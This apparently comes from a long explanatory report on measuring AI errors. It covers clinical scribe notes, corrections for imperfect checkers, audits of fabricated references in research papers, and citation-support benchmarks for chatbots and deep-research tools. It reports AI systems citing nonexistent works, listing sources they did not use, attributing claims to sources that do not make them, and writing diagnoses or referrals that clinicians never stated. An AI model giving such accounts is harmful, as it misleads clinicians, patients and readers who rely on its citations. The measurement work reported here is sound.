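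### Why neither figure is the true rate

There is no verified list of the errors in these notes, so the experiment can't show which standard is right. The strict standard probably leaves out real errors, judging by the clinicians' verdicts. The lenient standard counts minor and arguable problems, and if 97% of notes contain an "error", a hospital learns little about which notes are dangerous.

The 9.3% and 79.0% are shares of a deliberately long list of candidate errors that Claude proposed, not error rates for the scribes. If Claude had proposed another thousand weak candidates, both percentages would have fallen without any change in the notes. The share of notes with an error is more useful, but it misses errors that none of the 12 searches found. Nobody has checked the 7,780 candidates that Claude dropped as unimportant before the review, so this share also misses any real errors among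 them.

A hospital deciding whether a scribe is safe needs a standard that counts errors likely to affect care. A developer trying to improve the notes may prefer the lenient standard, since misplaced text is worth fixing too. Both need to keep the standard the same when they compare two products or two versions of one product. Fox and colleagues ran their strict panel only once, so nobody knows how much the result would change if they repeated it on the same notes.

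### Is a reasonable inference an error?

The strict instruction in that experiment exempted justified clinical inferences, such as a diagnosis that clearly follows from the symptoms. Researchers disagree about whether it should have. Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Literal Summarization* that reviewers should accept such inferences. They work for Augnito, which sells clinical documentation software, and tested LLM-written notes of 100 anonymised consultations.

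The study used two LLM judges. A literal judge marked any claim as a hallucination if nobody had directly stated it in the consultation, and found a mean hallucination rate of 35.2%. An inference-aware judge also accepted paraphrases, medical terms for everyday words, and conclusions that a trained clinician would reasonably draw. Its mean was 9.1%, close to the human annotators' 10.4%. Strictness raised the reported error rate here because the literal judge required direct evidence for every claim in the note. It lowered the rate in the scribe audit, where strict reviewers required stronger evidence before calling something an error.

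The drop from 35.2% to 9.1% doesn't measure the effect of inference alone. The inference-aware judge could also look up medical terms and drug names, and it checked each claim against facts from the whole consultation, not just the facts for one section of the note. In the paper's main example, ten claims changed from hallucinated to supported. Five were only rewordings, such as "emesis" for vomiting or a drug's generic name for the brand name the patient used. Hardly anyone would count those as errors, so the dispute is about the other five.

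The patient in that example has had burning stomach pain after meals for three weeks and has taken ibuprofen nearly every day for six months. The doctor stops the ibuprofen, prescribes a drug to protect the stomach and orders a test for a bacterium that causes ulcers. The doctor never says "peptic ulcer disease", but the note lists it as a diagnosis. Vachhani and colleagues consider this correct, because a clinical note is supposed to interpret the conversation and the doctor's actions make the suspected diagnosis fairly clear. They warn that developers who penalise such inferences will get notes that repeat the patient's words and leave out the medical reasoning.

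The opposing argument is that a note should record what the clinician concluded, not what the scribe inferred. The paper's scheme gives "Likely PUD" (peptic ulcer disease) as an example of a reasonable inference, but the note omits "likely", and the doctor had only ordered tests. This is the same error as in the invented note, except that here the doctor hadn't even mentioned the disease as a possibility. A later reader can't tell that the diagnosis came from software.

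Some of the other accepted inferences are harder to defend. The note includes a referral to a specialist if the symptoms persist, which the doctor never mentioned. The inference-aware judge accepted it because guidelines recommend it, but the note still misreports the consultation. The judge also accepted "Alert, in no acute distress" as a standard phrase for a patient with normal vital signs, though the transcript contains no vital signs. The note also lists a "15 pack-year" smoking history. The patient had smoked for about 15 years but didn't say how much, so the figure is correct only if the patient averaged a pack a day.

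Vachhani and colleagues say that their more permissive judge still catches real fabrications. Their two examples are a family history of colorectal cancer and an allergy to sulfonamides, neither of which is in the note they print. Both are easy to reject, so they don't show whether the judge would catch a plausible fabrication, such as a normal abdominal examination in a patient with stomach pain. Scribes often make this kind of error.

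The close match with the human annotators is also weaker evidence than it looks. The paper compares average rates and doesn't report how often the judge and the annotators agreed on individual claims. It doesn't describe the rule the annotators followed, either. If their instructions were to accept reasonable inferences, the match shows that the judge can apply that rule but doesn't show that the rule is right.

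The best solution is probably to count inferences separately. A study could report one rate for claims that contradict the consultation or have no basis in it, and another for reasonable conclusions that the clinician never stated. The clinician could then confirm or delete each inference before signing the note. The distinction already has legal consequences in Australia, where, according to Fox and colleagues, the regulator treats a scribe as a medical device if it produces a diagnosis or recommendation that the clinician didn't state, but not if it only transcribes conversations.

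### When the reviewers differ as well as the rule

In a study by Bergman and colleagues (2026), which Fox and colleagues describe, an automatic reviewer found errors in 24.4% of AI-written notes, while clinicians working without its help found errors in 6.2% of the same notes. The study covered 385 simulated consultations in five countries, and all its researchers worked for the company whose scribe they were testing.

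This gap is harder to interpret than the one in the Augnito study, because people may miss errors that they would have counted if they had seen them. If the automatic reviewer was right about every note and the clinicians raised no false alarms, the clinicians caught only about 25% of the notes with errors, which is similar to the share of planted errors that physicians caught in AI-drafted messages. If instead the clinicians were right about every note and the automatic reviewer flagged all the notes that they did, it also flagged about 19% of the clean notes. The truth could be anywhere between these two cases, or the reviewers could have been applying different standards. The company at least made this uncertainty visible by publishing both rates. If it had published only the 6.2%, readers would have seen an error rate about a quarter of the one the automatic reviewer found.

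### Correcting for an imperfect checker

When researchers know how often a checker makes mistakes, they can estimate the true error rate from the share of notes it flags. Epidemiologists use the same correction, known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

Let p be the true share of notes with an error. The checker flags some of these correctly, and they make up p × sensitivity of all notes. It also flags some clean notes by mistake, and they make up (1 − p) × (1 − specificity). Together:

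flagged rate = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

Collecting the terms that contain p gives

flagged rate = (1 − specificity) + p × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

and therefore

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a checker flags 12% of notes, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95. The estimate is (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.95 − 1), or 0.07 ÷ 0.75, which is 9.3%. Here is how it changes with other values:

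| Sensitivity | Specificity | Estimated true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.95 | 9.3% |
| 0.70 | 0.95 | 10.8% |
| 0.80 | 0.90 | 2.9% |
| 0.80 | 0.85 | −4.6% |

Lowering the sensitivity by ten points barely changes the result, but lowering the specificity by five points cuts it by more than two-thirds. Specificity matters more because most notes are clean, so even a small false-alarm rate produces many flags. The negative rate in the last row is impossible. A checker with a specificity of 0.85 should flag about 15% of notes even when all of them are clean, and more when some contain errors, so 12% means that chance has affected the result or that one of the checker's rates is wrong.

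The correction assumes the researchers know the checker's sensitivity and specificity precisely, which they seldom do. If they measured specificity on 200 clean notes and the checker passed 190, the 95% confidence interval for specificity runs from about 91% to 97%. With a sensitivity of 0.80 and 12% of notes flagged, the estimated true error rate could be anything from about 4% to 12%, before allowing for uncertainty in the sensitivity or in the share of notes flagged.

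The correction also assumes that the checker performs as well on the notes being studied as on the notes it was tested on. Composo's researchers built a pipeline to find omissions. On notes with planted errors, it had a sensitivity of 24.6% and a false-alarm rate of 2.7%. It flagged about 32% of 261 notes from the three commercial scribes. With these numbers, the formula gives a true rate of 135%, which is impossible, so the pipeline's rates on planted errors clearly didn't apply to the real notes. Researchers who want to use the correction have to measure both rates on a random sample of the notes they are studying.

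Even then, someone has to apply a review standard to decide which notes in the sample contain errors. In the scribe experiment, if the strict panel's verdicts are taken as the truth, the lenient reviewer has a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 23%, and the formula turns the reviewer's 79.0% into the panel's 10.3%. Taking the lenient verdicts as the truth instead gives the panel a sensitivity of 13% and a specificity of 100%, and the formula turns 10.3% into 79.0%. The formula works equally well in both directions, so it can't determine which standard to use.

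Asking clinicians to decide doesn't fully solve this, because they can disagree. In another study by Bergman's team, cited by Fox and colleagues, ten clinicians judged whether flagged errors in notes were genuine. Their chance-corrected agreement (Gwet's AC1) was only 0.24, so a checker's measured specificity would depend on which of the ten supplied the labels.

### The Pieces Technologies settlement

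The meaning of an advertised error rate became a legal matter in Texas. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that summarises patients' records and drafts clinical notes. According to Healthcare Dive, the company advertised a "critical" hallucination rate below 0.001% and a "severe" hallucination rate below one in 100,000, which is the same limit. Manatt's *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company* reports that at least four Texas hospitals had received the software.

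The Texas attorney general alleged that the figures were probably inaccurate and might have deceived the hospitals. The state announced a settlement with Pieces on 18 September 2024 in *Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement in First-of-its-Kind Healthcare Generative AI Investigation* (2024). Pieces denied any wrongdoing, stood by its error rate and said the settlement wasn't financial. No court ruled on whether the rate was accurate.

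Under the agreement, Pieces must clearly and conspicuously disclose what the metrics in its advertising mean. According to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*, the company can instead have a third party substantiate them. The agreement lasts five years, though Pieces told HIPAA Journal that the state could end it after one year on request.

Disclosing the definition matters because "less than one in 100,000" could refer to notes, sentences or single claims, and "severe" could cover many errors or hardly any. At one severe error per 100,000 sentences, a hospital whose notes are 25 sentences long would see one in about 4,000 notes. At one per 100,000 notes, it would see 25 times fewer. To be 95% confident that the true rate was below one in 100,000, reviewers would have to check about 300,000 outputs and find no severe hallucinations, and that assumes they never miss one.

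Fox and colleagues report that NHS England tells organisations adopting a scribe to obtain the supplier's rate of errors and omissions, but doesn't set a standard for how the supplier should measure it. Two suppliers could therefore both comply but report rates that buyers can't compare.

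## Counting references to works that do not exist

A fabricated reference is a citation to a work that does not exist. Checking for one takes no medical judgement, whereas reviewers can disagree about whether a clinical note should have kept the word "possibly". Databases of published research already cover hundreds of millions of works, so researchers have been able to search millions of papers for fabricated references. Even so, two audits of the same archive can report rates that differ by a factor of 20. A program can fail to find a work that exists, and some references are only partly correct.

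### How to check that a work exists

A program extracts each reference from a paper and splits it into parts such as title, authors and year. It searches databases such as Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar for the title and compares the closest results with the reference. The comparison has to allow for small differences, because authors make typing errors and software misreads PDFs. People then check whatever the program couldn't match. *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026), an investigation by the journal *Nature*, checked each reference by hand, trying its link, searching the web, and finally looking through the archives of the journal that had supposedly published the work.

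In *GHOSTCITE*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) compared titles by counting the characters they would have to add, delete or change to turn one into the other. They counted two titles as a match if their similarity was above 0.9, which allows for one or two different words in a long title. References to real works can score lower. Sixteen papers in their collection cite "Augmix: A simple method to improve robustness and uncertainty under data shift", but the real title is "AugMix: A Simple Data Processing Method to Improve Robustness and Uncertainty". The titles differ by 33 changes and the longer one has 78 characters, so their similarity is 1 − 33/78, or 0.58. The error probably comes from OpenReview's "cite" button, which supplies the wrong title.

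Other real works fail because the databases don't list them. Theses, workshop papers and articles in regional journals are often missing. Xu and colleagues' program flagged 2,530 references, which 16 research assistants took about a month to check. They found that 1,301 were real works, 490 were websites or other non-academic sources, and only 739 were invalid.

The program may also misread the reference list. In January 2026, Kemal İlter reported that 17% of the references in 50 survey papers about LLMs could not be traced to any work. After a question from a reader, İlter repeated the audit using the papers' source files instead of text extracted from PDFs, and found that only 0.14% of the references, or 13 of 9,012, were fabricated (İlter, 2026, *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*). The first program had mistaken pieces of tables for references and had broken identifiers by joining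 them to the words that followed. None of the 939 references it called "phantoms" was fabricated. It had also failed to extract any references from 16 of the papers, which contained nine of the 13 fabricated ones.

Nine of the 13 references mixed details of real works with invented ones. One had the correct identifier for "Self-Refine", a real paper on arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before peer review. But it listed invented authors and had "with GPT-4" added to the title. A program that checks only identifiers would accept this reference, and one that checks only titles might classify it as a careless citation. Automatically comparing authors exposed only two of the nine, mainly because the altered titles often no longer led to the real works. Audits differ on whether to count such a reference as a fabrication or as a real work cited very badly.

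### Audits of preprints and medical papers

The largest audit is *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which covers 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The papers come from the preprint sites arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, and from PubMed Central, an archive of published medical research.

A search by title matched 95.1% of the references. The researchers used an LLM to remove references to non-academic sources and repair badly extracted titles, which left 1.54% unmatched. They then searched for these on Google Scholar. Far too many still remained unmatched to check by hand, so the researchers estimated the number of fabrications from the change in the unmatched share over time. That share had been roughly stable until late 2022, when ChatGPT came out. The earlier mismatches came from obscure works and extraction errors rather than LLMs, so the researchers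 used the earlier share as a baseline and counted only the excess.

Suppose 1.2% of references were unmatched before ChatGPT and 1.6% in 2025. The estimated share of fabricated references would be the difference, 0.4%, or 4,000 per million. The estimate wouldn't show which of the 16,000 unmatched references per million were fabricated.

By August 2025, the excess was 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, which hosts papers in social science, law and the humanities. Zhao and colleagues projected the trend to the end of the year and estimated 146,932 fabricated references for 2025.

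This method assumes that ordinary mismatches stayed at their old level. They may have increased, for example because authors began citing more recent works that databases didn't yet list. But the same rise appeared in four collections with different subjects and extraction methods, and it was larger in papers whose wording suggested LLM use, so LLMs are probably the main cause. The method also misses some fabrications. It checks only titles, and it accepts a work that nobody can find if Google Scholar shows that several papers have cited it, so a fabricated reference can pass if other authors copy it.

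In *Fabricated citations*, a letter to *The Lancet*, Topaz, Roguin and colleagues (2026) searched 2.5 million papers from PubMed Central and identified fabricated references one by one. Their software compared each reference with the record for its PubMed identifier, a number that PubMed assigns to each article. An LLM then screened out mismatches that were only differences in formatting. The software classed a reference as fabricated only if it couldn't find the work in any of four databases. It found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. Three reviewers checked a sample of 500 entries, and the researchers used the results to estimate the software's precision at 91%.

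In 2023, one paper in 2,828 contained a fabricated reference. This rose to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026 (up to 18 February), about a tenfold increase since 2023. News reports often give a twelvefold increase, which refers to the number of fabricated references per 10,000 papers. That number rose from about four in 2023 to 51.3 in the last quarter of 2025. The cause is less certain than the trend. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), the researchers thought that paper mills, which sell fraudulent papers, and changes in journal indexing might also have contributed.

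Both audits covered PubMed Central, but Zhao and colleagues' rate is about 20 times higher. Topaz and colleagues checked an average of 39 references per paper, so their 51.3 fabrications per 10,000 papers is about 0.013% of references, compared with Zhao and colleagues' 0.27%. Much of the gap is probably because Topaz and colleagues skipped the 23% of references that had no PubMed identifier. A work that doesn't exist has no identifier of its own, so their software could catch a fabricated reference only if it had a wrong identifier. They didn't measure how many fabrications they missed. Their rates are good evidence of a rise but probably greatly underestimate the total.

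### Audits of conference papers

Xu and colleagues checked 56,381 papers from eight conferences on AI and computer security, published from 2020 to 2025. They found at least one invalid reference in 1.07% of the papers, although only 0.03% of all references were invalid. Of the 739 invalid references, 603 were untraceable and 136 were real works with wrong details. The share of papers affected was already between 0.76% and 0.98% every year from 2020 to 2024, so many of these errors have nothing to do with LLMs. The share rose to 1.61% in 2025. If the average for 2020 to 2024 is the baseline, as in Zhao and colleagues' method, the excess in 2025 is about 0.7 percentage points.

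Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026), in *Phantom References*, report a much higher rate. About one in 20 papers at the 2025 NeurIPS and USENIX Security conferences had at least two references that were probably fabricated. GPTZero, a company that sells a checking tool, scanned 4,841 papers from the same year's NeurIPS and listed 100 confirmed fabrications in 51 of them. Here are the three results for NeurIPS:

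| Audit | Years | What counts | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTZero | 2025 | Confirmed fabrications not reported before | 1.1% with at least one |
| Xu and colleagues | 2020–2025 | No matching title, or a real work with wrong details, confirmed by hand | 1.5% with at least one |
| Russinovich and colleagues | 2025 | No such work, or a substantially wrong list of authors | About 5% with at least two |

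Russinovich and colleagues call their definition conservative because it ignores wrong years and venues. But it counts a real title with invented authors as a fabrication, while Xu and colleagues' program would accept that reference because it compares only titles. Xu and colleagues' rate also includes earlier years, when fabrications were rarer. The rates may also differ because Xu and colleagues' assistants rejected most of their program's flags, while Russinovich and colleagues rechecked unresolved references with a web search and describe those that remained only as likely fabrications, some of which may be real works.

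The rise in 2025 appears in other conferences too. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe examined papers from three language technology conferences. Naddaf and Quill report that the share of these papers with a potentially fabricated reference rose from about 0.3% in 2024 to 2.6% in 2025.

### Asking models for references

Experiments that ask models for references find far higher rates. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten models for references in four fields, including biomedical research and structural engineering. The models produced 69,557 references, and Naser's program searched three databases for them. The share it couldn't confirm ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5 mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

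These rates depend heavily on the threshold for a match. The program scored each reference out of 100, with up to 60 points for the title, 20 for the authors and 20 for the year. It awarded title points in proportion to the share of different words across the model's title and the real title that appeared in both. Suppose a real title has ten different words, five of them in a subtitle, and the model omits the subtitle but gets the authors and year right. The reference gets 30 + 20 + 20 = 70 points. Naser's main analysis required 80, so it would count this reference as hallucinated.

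Lowering the threshold to 65 reduces the overall rate from 41.7% to 17.4%, with individual models ranging from 9.3% to 23.8%. It also moves Kimi K2.5 from sixth place to last. The lower threshold seems more accurate, because when Naser had another LLM search the web for 75 references that scored between 65 and 79, it judged 71 of them to be real.

Xu and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 13 models and found that from 14% to 95% of references were invented, depending on the model. They asked for 10, 20 or 30 references at a time in 40 areas of computer science, which may have led models to invent references when they could produce only a few suitable real ones. The request also mattered in Naser's experiment, where models did worse when asked for recent works than for foundational ones, and none gave formal citations when the prompt didn't ask for them. The models in both experiments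 are now old.

None of these rates can be compared with those in published papers, because authors find many of their references without a chatbot and remove some of the fabricated ones. If authors get a tenth of their references from a chatbot, a fifth of those are fabricated, and the authors remove four fifths of the fabrications, then about 0.4% of the references in their papers will be fabricated (0.1 × 0.2 × 0.2). The same model could therefore produce a rate of 20% in an experiment and 0.4% in papers.

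Moderators and reviewers remove some fabricated references. According to *Source or It Didn't Happen* (2026), the organisers of ICLR 2026 rejected 647 submissions for fabricated references. But Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of the non-existent references submitted to arXiv get past its moderators. They also found the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references, and estimate that 85.3% of the fabricated references remained.

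Tools that search a database before they answer should fabricate fewer references than a chatbot working from memory. In a small, informal test, Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, checked 100 references from two such tools, Consensus and Undermind. An automatic checker flagged seven as especially suspicious, but all seven were real works with faulty details. Tay explains that a simple program can compare every citation in an answer with the list of papers the tool retrieved and reject any that isn't on it.

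### Checking tools and arXiv's penalties

Researchers have also built tools to check the references in a finished paper. In *CiteAudit*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) describe one that extracts references from a PDF, searches the web and Google Scholar, and has an LLM compare each reference with the results. They tested it and several other checkers on 2,889 correct references and 467 faulty ones from real papers. They counted a reference as faulty if the work didn't exist or if important details, such as the authors, were wrong.

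| Checker | Faulty references caught | Correct references wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| CiteAudit's tool | 95.1% | 5.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75.2% | 14.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 78.4% | 47.7% |
| GPTZero | 72.4% | 47.0% |

The tool's developers also designed the test, so it may have favoured their tool. For a second test, they made faulty references by altering real ones. GPT-5.2 wrongly flagged none of the 3,586 correct references in that test, but it wrongly flagged nearly half of the correct ones in the table. As with planted errors in clinical notes, a good score on artificial cases doesn't guarantee a good score on real ones.

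Even a 5.2% false-alarm rate is a problem when fabrications are rare. In the test, 14% of the references were faulty. If only 40 of 10,000 references were faulty, the tool would catch 38 of them but also flag about 514 correct ones, so only about one flag in 15 would be right. A journal could use the flags to decide which references to check by hand, but not to accuse an author.

arXiv announced penalties for unchecked AI output in May 2026. 404 Media quotes Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, as saying that authors face a one-year ban if there is "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check what an LLM wrote. Examples include fabricated references and leftover remarks from the chatbot. After the ban, a peer-reviewed journal or conference must accept their papers before arXiv will.

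arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, described a slightly milder policy to CERN Courier (2026) in July. Suspended authors can ask for reinstatement, and only some must submit peer-reviewed work first. After three such papers, arXiv usually lifts the restriction. It normally holds all co-authors responsible, but not people whose names someone added without their consent.

Research-integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). Requiring very strong evidence makes sense when so many automatic flags are wrong, but someone has to gather it, and Zhao and colleagues estimate that more than 3,000 fabricated references appeared on arXiv in August 2025 alone. Searching for fabricated references also misses authors who cite a real paper for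 a claim it doesn't contain, a problem Zhao and colleagues consider more common than fabrication and harder to detect.

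## Testing whether a cited source supports the sentence

A reader who follows a citation to a real paper may assume that the paper supports the sentence. To check, someone has to read the paper and compare it with the sentence, which takes longer than looking up a title and leaves more room for disagreement.

### Citation recall and citation precision

Researchers use two standard measures:

citation recall = sentences that their citations fully support ÷ all sentences that need a citation

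citation precision = citations that help to support their sentence ÷ all citations

Here is an invented paragraph about an invented bridge, with letters for its six citations:

> The Harwick Bridge opened in 1931 and is 412 metres long (A, B). It carries 20,000 vehicles a day (C). Engineers closed a lane in 2019 after they found cracks (D, E). The repairs will cost £40 million and finish in 2027 (F). It is the longest bridge in the county.

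| Sentence | What the sources contain | Fully supported? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening and length | A has only the year, B only the length | Yes, by A and B together | A, B |
| Traffic | C has 20,000 vehicles a week | No | None |
| Lane closure | D has the date and the reason, E only the date | Yes, by D | D |
| Repairs | F has the 2027 date but no cost | No | None |
| Longest in the county | No citation | No | None |

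Citation recall is two out of five, or 40%, and citation precision is three out of six, or 50%.

The table follows the rules in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023). A citation that supports only part of a sentence counts if the sentence's citations together support all of it and none of them does so alone. A and B meet this condition. E doesn't, because D supports the whole sentence alone, and F doesn't, because no source gives the cost. F scores zero, the same as C, although F is half right and C is wrong. Splitting the paragraph into claims would give F's sentence some credit and raise recall from 40% to 63%, because five of the paragraph's eight claims have support.

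Liu and colleagues used a test from Rashkin and colleagues' "attributable to identified sources" framework to decide whether a source supports a sentence. The reader puts "According to this source" in front of the sentence and judges whether the result is correct. The test measures faithfulness rather than factuality, so "According to F, the repairs will cost £40 million" fails because F doesn't give that figure, even if it is the true cost.

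### From search engines to live web pages

In early 2023, Liu and colleagues ran 1,450 queries through each of four search engines that wrote answers with citations (Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat). The 34 annotators treated every statement about the world, even an obvious one, as needing a citation. On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of sentences, and 74.5% of citations supported their sentence. This second percentage tended to be lower for answers that seemed more useful. The researchers suspected that some engines copied or closely paraphrased web pages, which made the text well supported but not always relevant to the query.

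Reading every cited page takes a lot of work, so Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) automated citation checking in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*. Their benchmark, ALCE, has 3,000 questions and a fixed collection of 100-word passages for models to cite. An entailment model tests whether the cited passages imply each sentence. When calculating precision, ALCE discounts a citation if it doesn't support the sentence alone and the other citations support the sentence without it. Precision for the bridge paragraph is again 50% under this rule. On questions that needed long explanations, even the best models lacked full citation support about half the time.

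A model can get nearly perfect citation scores on ALCE by copying out a passage and citing it. Gao and colleagues therefore also scored answers for correctness and fluency, which exposed the copying.

ALCE became the field's common benchmark. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025), a survey, found that nine studies had reused it and that researchers had reused only one other benchmark. But chatbots now search the live web and cite whole pages instead of short passages. Newer tests keep the two measures, or close variants, but download the cited pages and have an LLM judge read them.

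### Medical answers

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, built a checker of this kind called SourceCheckup. They used it on seven models' answers to 800 common medical questions, checking about 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of answers were not fully supported by the sources they cited. Doctors independently assessed the results and broadly confirmed them.

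For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements were unsupported, and nearly half of the answers had at least one unsupported statement. Like the errors in clinical notes, these statements were probably concentrated in certain answers. An article by Stanford's AI institute, HAI, reports that errors were more likely in answers to laypeople's questions, which is worrying because laypeople are less able to notice them.

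### News assistants

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, tested how AI assistants answer questions about news. In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Their journalists rated 2,709 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45% and a significant sourcing problem in 31%. Sourcing problems included claims that the cited source didn't support and answers with no sources.

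Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. Without Gemini, the overall rate would have been about 18%. The wording of the questions may explain part of Gemini's result. Each question began with a request such as "Use DW sources where possible", and Gemini often wrote "according to" the broadcaster without linking to anything the broadcaster had published. Ordinary users seldom make such requests, so they may encounter sourcing problems less often.

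The citations in these examples failed in several ways. ChatGPT gave detailed figures for China's exports, many of which were in neither of the sources it cited. Asked about the renaming of the Gulf of Mexico, Perplexity listed nine articles but used only three, and one of the unused articles was about a 2012 mumps outbreak. The Finnish broadcaster Yle called such references "ceremonial citations". In another answer, Perplexity found nothing on a Georgian broadcaster's site about whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, but it cited the broadcaster as saying that he hadn't.

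The broadcasters compete with these assistants for audiences, and one of them, CBC/Radio-Canada, is suing OpenAI, so they weren't neutral judges. Their rates also describe whole answers, so they can't be compared with citation recall. The BBC's own results suggest improvement, with the share of answers that had a significant problem falling from 51% in its earlier study to 37% in this one.

### Real references with unsupported content

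*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) measured fabricated references and unsupported content separately. In one example, a model cited a real paper about SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, for the claim that the questions cover "time-sensitive knowledge". The paper requires answers that don't change over time.

HalluHard has 950 opening questions about law, research, medicine and coding. An LLM playing the user asks two follow-up questions in each conversation, and the tested model has to cite sources for its factual claims. In the first three fields, the researchers took up to five claims from each answer, and an LLM judge searched for the cited source and read it in full, including PDFs. Here are the results for research questions:

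| Model | Wrong reference | Content not supported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking with web search | 6.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 7.0% | 29.5% |

Web search removed most of the wrong references but much less of the unsupported content. At least 45% of the claims by GPT-5.2 with web search cited a real source that didn't support them. This minimum assumes that every wrong reference also had unsupported content. Fan and colleagues think one reason for the unsupported content is that many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the links they found. Between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in a model's first answer appeared again later in the conversation.

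These rates are higher than most users would see, because the researchers wanted a hard test and drew half of the research questions from papers with few citations. Newer models have also replaced the ones they tested. The judge checked only claims with a reference, so the rates are closer to citation precision than to recall. A model could lower its rate by leaving doubtful claims uncited.

### Long reports by deep-research tools

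A deep-research tool searches the web repeatedly and writes a long report with citations. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write such reports on 130 research queries. For each citation, they checked whether the link worked, whether the page was on the right topic, and whether it supported the facts in the sentence. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were on topic, but the share of pages that supported the facts ranged from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5.

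The scoring rule is harsh on sources that each support only part of a sentence, because the judge compares the sentence with one source at a time. In the bridge paragraph, A and B would both fail, since neither gives both the year and the length. Only D would pass, so the paragraph would score 17%, although its citation precision is 50%.

Onweller and colleagues also varied how often two of the models could use their search tools. As the limit rose from 2 uses to 150, the share of citations that supported the facts fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers blame information overload. But a model that has read more pages may also write more detailed sentences or combine several sources in one sentence, and the scoring rule penalises both. The experiment is therefore good evidence that more searching doesn't fix citations, but weaker evidence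 that it makes models misread their sources.

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites DeepResearch Bench, a set of 100 research tasks on which citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. It also cites DRACO, whose tasks came from real use of Perplexity. The best system on DRACO scored 65% for citation quality. Onweller and colleagues took some of their queries from DeepResearch Bench but found much lower rates. The models, search tools and scoring rules all differed, so these results can't show whether the tools are getting better.

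A sentence without adequate citations isn't always an invention. Many deep-research tools divide the work among several LLM components. One summarises web pages, another writes notes from the summaries, and a third writes the report, so a citation can get lost on the way. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, compared each component's output with its own input in three open-source tools. They sorted the errors into four types:

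- The input doesn't support the sentence.
- The sentence relies on material that had no citation in the input.
- The input had a citation, but the sentence has none.
- The sentence has citations, but not all the ones it needs.

In Nvidia's AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in the final reports came from the component that writes the report. About 31% of those errors were sentences that the component's input didn't support. The rest were citation mistakes, which a developer can fix without making the model more truthful. Summarising one page at a time produced far fewer errors than combining several. In a tool called MS-Agent, summaries of single pages had errors in 0.9% of sampled sentences, while AI-Q's summaries of all the pages from a search had errors in 62%.

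Hirsch and colleagues then told the writing component to avoid uncited material, and separately gave it extracts from the original pages instead of notes. These changes raised citation recall by 5% without making the reports worse. All these figures depend on an LLM judge, whose labels matched people's for 76% of 50 sentences.

### Pages that the judge can't read

Some cited pages are behind paywalls or block automatic downloads, so the judge can't tell whether they support the sentence. Suppose 70 of 100 citations support their sentence, 15 don't, and 15 lead to pages the judge can't open. Precision is 70% if the researchers count the unreadable pages as failures and 82% if they exclude them. The true figure could be anywhere from 70% to 85%.

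Studies differ in how they treat cited pages that can't be opened. Onweller and colleagues counted a blocked page as a link that didn't work. Fan and colleagues recorded technical failures separately, and left out Gemini with web search because their judge couldn't open the links it returned. In *CompareDR* (2026), a test of deep-research reports, the judge has a separate label for insufficient material and is instructed not to treat a failed download as a contradiction. It also judges the citation and the fact separately. If a different source confirms the bridge's £40 million repair bill, the fact becomes supported, but citation F still doesn't support it.

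A page can support a sentence and still be a poor source for it. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, treats the quality of a source as a separate problem from whether it exists and whether it supports the claim. The EBU's journalists found an answer about Chinese exports that listed an eBay page as a source, and a serious answer about why people dislike Tesla that used a satirical column as one. According to *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI research tools, no current benchmark checks all four of the claim, its citation, the passage and the reliability of the source.

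### Citations the model did not use

Suppose a model has learned that the Harwick Bridge opened in 1931. It writes the date from memory, then finds and cites a page that gives the same year. The page supports the sentence, but the model would have written 1931 even if the page had given 1913.

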